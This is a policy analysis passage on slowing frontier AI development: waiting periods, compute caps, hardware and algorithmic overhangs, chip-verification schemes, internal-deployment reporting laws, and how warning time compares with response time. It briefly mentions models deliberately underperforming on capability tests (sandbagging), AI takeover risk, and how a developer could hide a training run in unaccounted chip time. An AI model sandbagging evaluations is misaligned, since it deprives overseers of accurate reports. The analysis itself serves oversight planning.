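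By rough arithmetic, starting a training run six weeks late can set research back by only a few days, because the later run has better algorithms and more chips. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it rises by about 31% in six weeks. A run that would have taken 100 days from November could then reach the same level in about 76 days from January, so the finished model would be 18 days late instead of 42. If that model is only a step towards a dangerous one, the delay matters mainly because the model would have sped up research. Suppose it would have made research 15% to 20% faster than existing models do. Going without it for 18 days would then set research back two to three days.

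The AI Futures Project's model is more elaborate than this, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay. The answer would also change if the next model were the dangerous one, because its training would then be the last ingredient. The delay would be closer to 18 days, or the full six weeks if Anthropic gained nothing from the wait.

### Why a short wait can matter more

A 14-day wait applies to every new model and slows the use of AI in research, so it may not be weaker than a six-week delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The project's own estimates are for two earlier points, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

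| Wait before a new model can help with research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Suppose each new AI model doubles the speed of research. A company that has to use the previous model for 60 days loses 30 days of progress, and over four models it loses 120 days. Gould and Bostock explain that it doesn't lose more because the older model is only slightly behind. These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. All the figures come from versions of one quantitative model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

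The wait may improve warning more than it delays transformative AI. Evaluators would have 60 to 90 days to study a finished model before it helped to build anything else. A delay before pretraining would give them no new model to study. Some of the benefit would depend on the rules for the waiting period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company should file a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the period ends. Without such a record, outsiders could hardly tell when the period had started.

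### Which overhang each restriction builds

| Restriction | What keeps growing | Main overhang when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on large training runs | Chips, algorithms and data | Hardware and algorithms |
| Limit on chip production | Algorithms and data | Algorithms |
| Limit on research | Chips and data | Hardware |

A pause on training runs could build the largest overhang. If chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, the first run after a one-year pause could use about 10.7 times as much effective compute as the last run before the pause. The figure would probably be lower, since researchers couldn't test ideas at full scale during the pause. annawang prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying their training, partly because of this algorithmic overhang.

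Limiting chip production is a good way to prevent a hardware overhang, because no spare chips pile up and factories need time to make more once the limit ends. But it wouldn't do much to stop progress, because research could continue on small machines, as Barnett's list of innovations that needed little compute suggests. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, existing chips could do 27 times as much after three years. A dangerous system would then need less hardware, and more groups would have enough to build one.

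*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research while keeping chips in use. AI companies would disclose how they use their chips, with independent auditors to check, and then devote less of their computing to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety.

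Those chips would be available for research as soon as the cap ended. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research before the cap. If it went from 15% back to 64% after a year in which its stock of chips had tripled, its research computing would increase about 13-fold. Larsen and Dean think the extra year would probably not be enough by itself to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting system.

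In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research computing as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the wait has more lasting effects.

### What each side can answer

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists the overhang among many ways a pause could go wrong. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended, and people would not have learned from living with weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until anyone could run a dangerous model on consumer hardware. Work might also move to less careful developers or into secret programmes. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) calls it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position.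 Leicht is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of progress, but complains that nobody has settled what that would mean in practice.

Supporters can reply that most of these objections apply only to freezing one ingredient and leaving the rest alone. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If all three stopped, no overhang would build up. A government could also lift a restriction in steps. Even if the stock of chips had grown 243-fold, a limit on training runs that rose threefold each year would spread the increase over five years. Critics would answer that the steps need the same enforcement as the ban, when every developer has more to gain from cheating.

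The fear of losing to China makes a long pause harder to sustain. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times more AI computing than China, not a lead of a few months in research. A slowdown that left the chips in place would keep that advantage, making pacing safer for America, but it would also keep the hardware overhang, which could make the later jump larger.

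Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, which would require an agreement with China, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that good safeguards and moderate caution will be enough. If they are right, a wait of 60 to 90 days is far too short, even if it creates very little overhang.

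Bostrom makes a case for pausing late and briefly. He considers only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die of disease or old age during a long delay. In one of his models, safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study, moving very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year before it slows down. A pause at that stage therefore improves safety more than an equally long pause years earlier. A short pause would also create little overhang, since a stock of chips that triples every year grows by only about a third in three months.

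Such a pause would add warning because it would fall between the sign and the arrival. But the developer has to recognise what stage it has reached and be far enough ahead of its competitors to stop, and Bostrom estimates that any company's current lead is a few months at most. If Byrnes is right that a new paradigm could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, or even within a single training run, the best moment to pause might be over before anyone agreed it had come.

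## Which signs can be seen, and whether a response fits the time

A government that hopes to pause at the right moment needs a sign it can recognise and enough time afterwards to act. The signs depend on which ingredient is missing, and some are visible only inside AI companies. Responses can also take years. The European Union will have needed more than six and a half years to get a central part of its AI law from proposal into use.

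### Data centres, chips and power

Hardware leaves the most public traces. Epoch AI's researchers find large data centres through news reports and satellite images, then use permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost (*Methodology*). The 13 American sites in the first version of Epoch AI's database held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). The current version covers an estimated 44%.

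GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the tracked sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI says the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Someone who sees construction begin therefore usually has a year or two before the chips are running. Companies order chips, memory and electricity earlier than that, but outsiders mostly see suppliers' totals and can't tell which customer will get what.

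If hardware is the last missing ingredient, each larger data centre should lead within months to a model that can do more of a person's job, trained in much the same way as the one before. Outsiders could then compare models' abilities with the computing power used to train them, and estimate how large a cluster transformative AI would need. If something else is missing, companies may build the same data centres, but some abilities will hardly improve. An observer needs test results as well as photographs of the data centres to tell these cases apart.

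The owner of a gigawatt data centre can easily conceal what its chips are doing, even though the site itself is hard to hide. A developer that serves millions of customers could move half its chips to a training run without building anything, and the site would look the same from above.

### Monitoring computing as algorithms improve

Governments could require information that satellites can't provide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries such as the United States and China might check each other's AI work. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips. Small sites can also work together on one training run. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could perform almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at full speed. Even at a third of that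 speed, they would pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

Inspectors would first count the chips and check that they stay in place, using cameras or tamper-resistant devices that report a chip's location. The owner would then keep a register of what the chips do, which inspectors could check by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. Finally, the owner would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

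If a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors account for 95% of their work over 100 days, 500,000 chip-days remain unexplained. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 1.16 million, so the owner can't have hidden one in the unexplained time. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years later training the same model would take only about 130,000 chip-days, and the unexplained 5% would be enough to train it almost four times. Inspectors would then have to account for about 99% of the work to rule it out.

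If training efficiency improves threefold a year and computing per dollar 1.3-fold, a run that costs $100 million today will cost about $430,000 in four years. A government could keep lowering its legal threshold to match, but the threshold would then apply to more and more people. A regulator can inspect five companies closely, but probably not every university department and start-up.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the data that can pass in and out of small groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still run models for customers, which takes little data transfer, but the groups could not exchange the constant updates that a large training run needs. This is one of the more practical ideas because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. However, the limit would not prevent training on ten chips, which is all Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need.

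His estimate of less than 2 × 10²² operations is less than 1/5,000 of California's threshold. The law's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further laws. If the last ingredient is an efficient new paradigm, computing power is the wrong thing to monitor.

### Signs of a new idea, new data or a working system

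Outsiders can learn about new algorithms from papers, conference talks and products, but a company can hide an algorithm by not publishing it. OpenAI kept a reasoning prototype unpublished for ten months, even though rumours got out. If a new paradigm is the last ingredient, the first public sign might be a paper in which a small system does something that the largest language models can't. Most such papers lead nowhere, so the sign will be weak until somebody repeats the result at a larger scale.

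*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written before OpenAI released its o3 reasoning model, lists signs that the public could use, including growing capital spending, wide use of AI agents for long tasks, and at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably in continual learning. But according to the essay, the most important question is how much AI speeds up AI research, and probably no one outside the leading companies could see this.

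People who work at those companies can see it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective, and these methods can reveal both large computers and ideas. But an employee still has to recognise what the idea means, and Byrnes's paradigm might come from a group too small to have a whistleblower.

Data purchases are harder to see than chip purchases but easier to see than new ideas. If data is the last ingredient, AI should improve one field at a time, soon after companies acquire records or build practice tasks for that field. Outsiders can look for licensing contracts, advertisements for specialists and growing robot fleets. Any of these might give months or years of notice, but a developer can avoid producing them by using records it already owns or by writing a better program to check its models' answers. Sometimes the evidence appears only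 afterwards, as when court documents revealed Meta's use of LibGen.

Capability tests give the best signs for technical integration. If only integration is missing, models will do well on separate steps but fail at complete jobs, and they will need fewer and fewer human corrections per job for some time before they can work alone. Anyone who pays for access can test this on a released model. But an unreleased model may already be better, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging).

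Adoption is the hardest ingredient to hide, because thousands of organisations have to change how they work. Surveys and sales figures can track it for years, but they leave out a developer's use of its own models, which is the most important use for anyone worried about loss of control.

### Who sees an unreleased model

Developers usually run their best models for weeks or months before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had from 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April. The period seems to have shortened since GPT-4, but it could lengthen again, because a company whose model speeds up AI research may prefer not to sell it to competitors.

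A government sees an unreleased model only if the company shares it or the law requires a report. The rules differ in whether they cover models that a company uses only internally:

| Rule | Internal models | Routine information | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
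| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered | Same as California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Disputed | Safety framework, and a model report when the model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Early access before release, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days' access to models with strong cyber abilities | No duty |

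Quarterly reports can easily miss a short period of internal use. Suppose a company reports every 91 days and starts using a new model internally at a random point in that cycle. If it announces the model 42 days later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, there is a 46% chance (42/91) that a report is due before the announcement. In the other 54% of cases, the state would learn of the model from the public announcement, unless the company volunteered an update.

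The reports also contain little evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. Neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before it has to review its safeguards, or which changes to a model require a new report. This matters because companies can modify an internal model continuously, without the numbered releases that customers see. California protects employees who report dangers, but according to Kwon and Casper, New York does not.

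The public gets even less, because the California law exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests, according to the text published by CounselStack. One reason for some secrecy is that a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, with some of this information kept private. The figures on use would be especially valuable, because a government could use them to see how much AI research is done by AI.

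Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think it probably does. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

The American federal government relies mostly on cooperation from AI companies. President Trump's June order gives agencies no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In late September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If Congress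 passed it without its own reporting rules for internal models, officials would gain the power to block models but have less information for deciding when to use it.

Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, and Anthropic has already begun to work with some. These evaluators could fill part of this gap, because they could see a prototype or a change in research practice months before a product appears. Other people would get that warning only if the evaluators were allowed to tell them.

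### How long law takes

The EU AI Act is the best-documented example of a binding response. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading language model, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties begin at different times:

| Part of the AI Act | Start date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
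| High-risk systems that stand alone, original date | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, new date | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk systems built into other products, new date | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The EU postponed its rules for these systems partly so that companies would first have the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Even the postponement took about eight months. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* records that the Commission proposed it in November 2025 and that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

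Smaller legislatures can move faster. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date, so companies have just over a year from the first signature to comply. Voluntary measures are faster still. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, about two months after the June order, although CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the White House had not published it.

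In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a day to greet another tree. Some of this slowness is useful because it gives companies and the public time to object to a bad rule. Legislators could shorten the process in an emergency, but they would have less chance to find mistakes.

### How long testing and safety research take

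Companies can test their models more often than legislators can change the law. In 2024, Anthropic's safety framework called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further training, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute takes about seven months to grow fourfold and nine months to grow sixfold, so the time limits would usually come first. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

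Effective compute grows about 80% in three months at that rate. Quarterly tests may be enough if ability improves smoothly, but a new algorithm or a better scaffold could change a model's abilities between two tests without a new training run. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Amodei would require a risk assessment both before a company trains each new frontier model and before it uses that model internally.

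Fixing a danger may take far longer than finding it with a test. Lifland expects safety work to take many years, and doubts that one or two will be enough to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. Nobody has measured how long this work takes, because nobody has finished it. In Bostrom's model, much of it goes faster once researchers have the actual system to study, but by then they could have only a few months left.

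Estimates of how soon tools for checking an agreement could be ready are somewhat firmer. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access to the sites, but most other methods need years of research first. One promising design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to check or restrict what it does. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A well-funded programme that started when they published this in November 2024 might have a working version by now.

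### Warning compared with response time

In the table, "measured" means that somebody recorded the interval in a past case. The interval for transformative AI may differ.

| Last ingredient | Sign and likely warning for outsiders | Useful response | Time the response needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Data centre construction: 1 to 3.6 years (measured) | Devices that check how chips are used | Under 2 years to design and test, plus installation (guess) |
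| New paradigm | First impressive result: 0 to 2 years (guess) | Alignment methods that work for it | Many years (guess) |
| Addition to existing models | None until release, after 6 weeks to 6 months of internal use (measured for two models) | Reports on internal models | Up to 3 months between reports (set by law), after a year or more to bring in the law (measured in New York) |
| Physical data | Growing robot fleets: 5 to 6 years (guess) | Binding safety law | 4 to 7 years (measured for the EU) |
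| Program that checks answers | Perhaps none, with weeks between its completion and large gains (guess) | Evaluators inside the companies | Months to appoint them (guess) |
| Technical integration | Longer tasks completed in tests: about 7 months from the first small network to the hardest one (measured for hacking) | Replacing weak computer systems | About 2 years for a slow organisation (guess) |
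| Adoption | Usage figures: decades (guess, though electrification took about thirty years) | Retraining, tax and labour law | 4 to 7 years (measured for a different kind of law) |

Adoption is the only ingredient for which the warning time is clearly longer than the time needed to respond. Hardware might also leave enough time if the tools already exist, and physical data might leave enough if legislators hurry. With a new algorithm, outsiders could easily run out of time, but almost every number behind that conclusion is a guess. If Byrnes is wrong and a new paradigm takes ten years to get from its first impressive result to superintelligence, a law as slow as the AI Act could still arrive first.

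The table also leaves out any delay between seeing the sign and starting to respond. In practice, people may argue about the sign for a year first. A government that needs three years to respond would then need at least four years of warning.

### What has to start before any sign

If a preparation takes L years and the first usable sign comes W years before transformative AI, work has to begin L − W years before the sign to finish in time. Suppose engineers need two years to develop a device that checks chips and two more to install it everywhere. If construction gives 18 months of warning, they should start two and a half years before construction of the decisive data centre becomes visible. Nobody will know that early which data centre will be decisive, so in practice they have to start without a sign.

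The same reasoning applies to alignment research, secure storage for model weights, and replacing old software in hospitals and power companies. All of these probably take longer than the warning time in at least one of the likely cases. It also applies to legal powers. A court may need months to decide whether an agency can inspect a company, but an agency that already has the power can send inspectors the same week.

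Reporting rules for internal models also have to come early, because the signs come from those reports. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to justify oversight, but only oversight can compel companies to provide it. Nuclear regulators avoid this by placing inspectors at power stations before anything goes wrong.

Other measures can wait. A government doesn't need to choose the exact limit on training runs until it knows what kind of system is dangerous, and it can write detailed rules for AI doctors or teachers as those products spread. Programmes for people who lose their jobs can also wait for some evidence of which jobs are disappearing, provided that officials have already worked out how to identify and pay those people. A temporary limit on chip use is worth preparing early, but it would be expensive to impose before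 a clear sign appears.

### The cost of acting early

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how California should carry out its new law, SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study supports SB 53 partly because the law generates evidence for later decisions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

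The AI Act shows how early rules can target the wrong kind of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems mainly by their intended use, such as choosing job applicants, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators later added those duties, which already apply, while many of the original rules won't apply until the end of 2027. The early work still had some value, because legislators could amend an existing bill instead of starting a new one in 2023.

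Costs also add up when most signs turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a government can spend $100 million now on a preparation that would prevent $10 billion of damage if a certain kind of AI arrives early. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected benefit is $500 million and the spending is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected benefit is $50 million, which is less than the preparation costs, and the money is better spent elsewhere. Nobody can currently tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance for most of these cases, so sceptics are right to ask for stronger evidence than a frightening story.

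Preparing in stages reduces the problem. A small team can develop and test a chip-checking device before anyone knows whether hardware will be the last missing ingredient. Governments can then wait for a stronger sign before fitting the device to millions of chips, which is expensive and intrusive. If the last ingredient turns out to be an algorithm that runs on ten chips, they will have wasted only the cost of the design.

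Some preparations also depend less on guessing the right kind of AI. Better security for power stations helps whether an attacker uses a language model or a brain-like system. An alignment method designed for language models, however, might be useless for a system that learns in another way. Safety researchers who think a new paradigm is likely therefore have reason to work on it before it produces impressive results, even though they may choose the wrong one.
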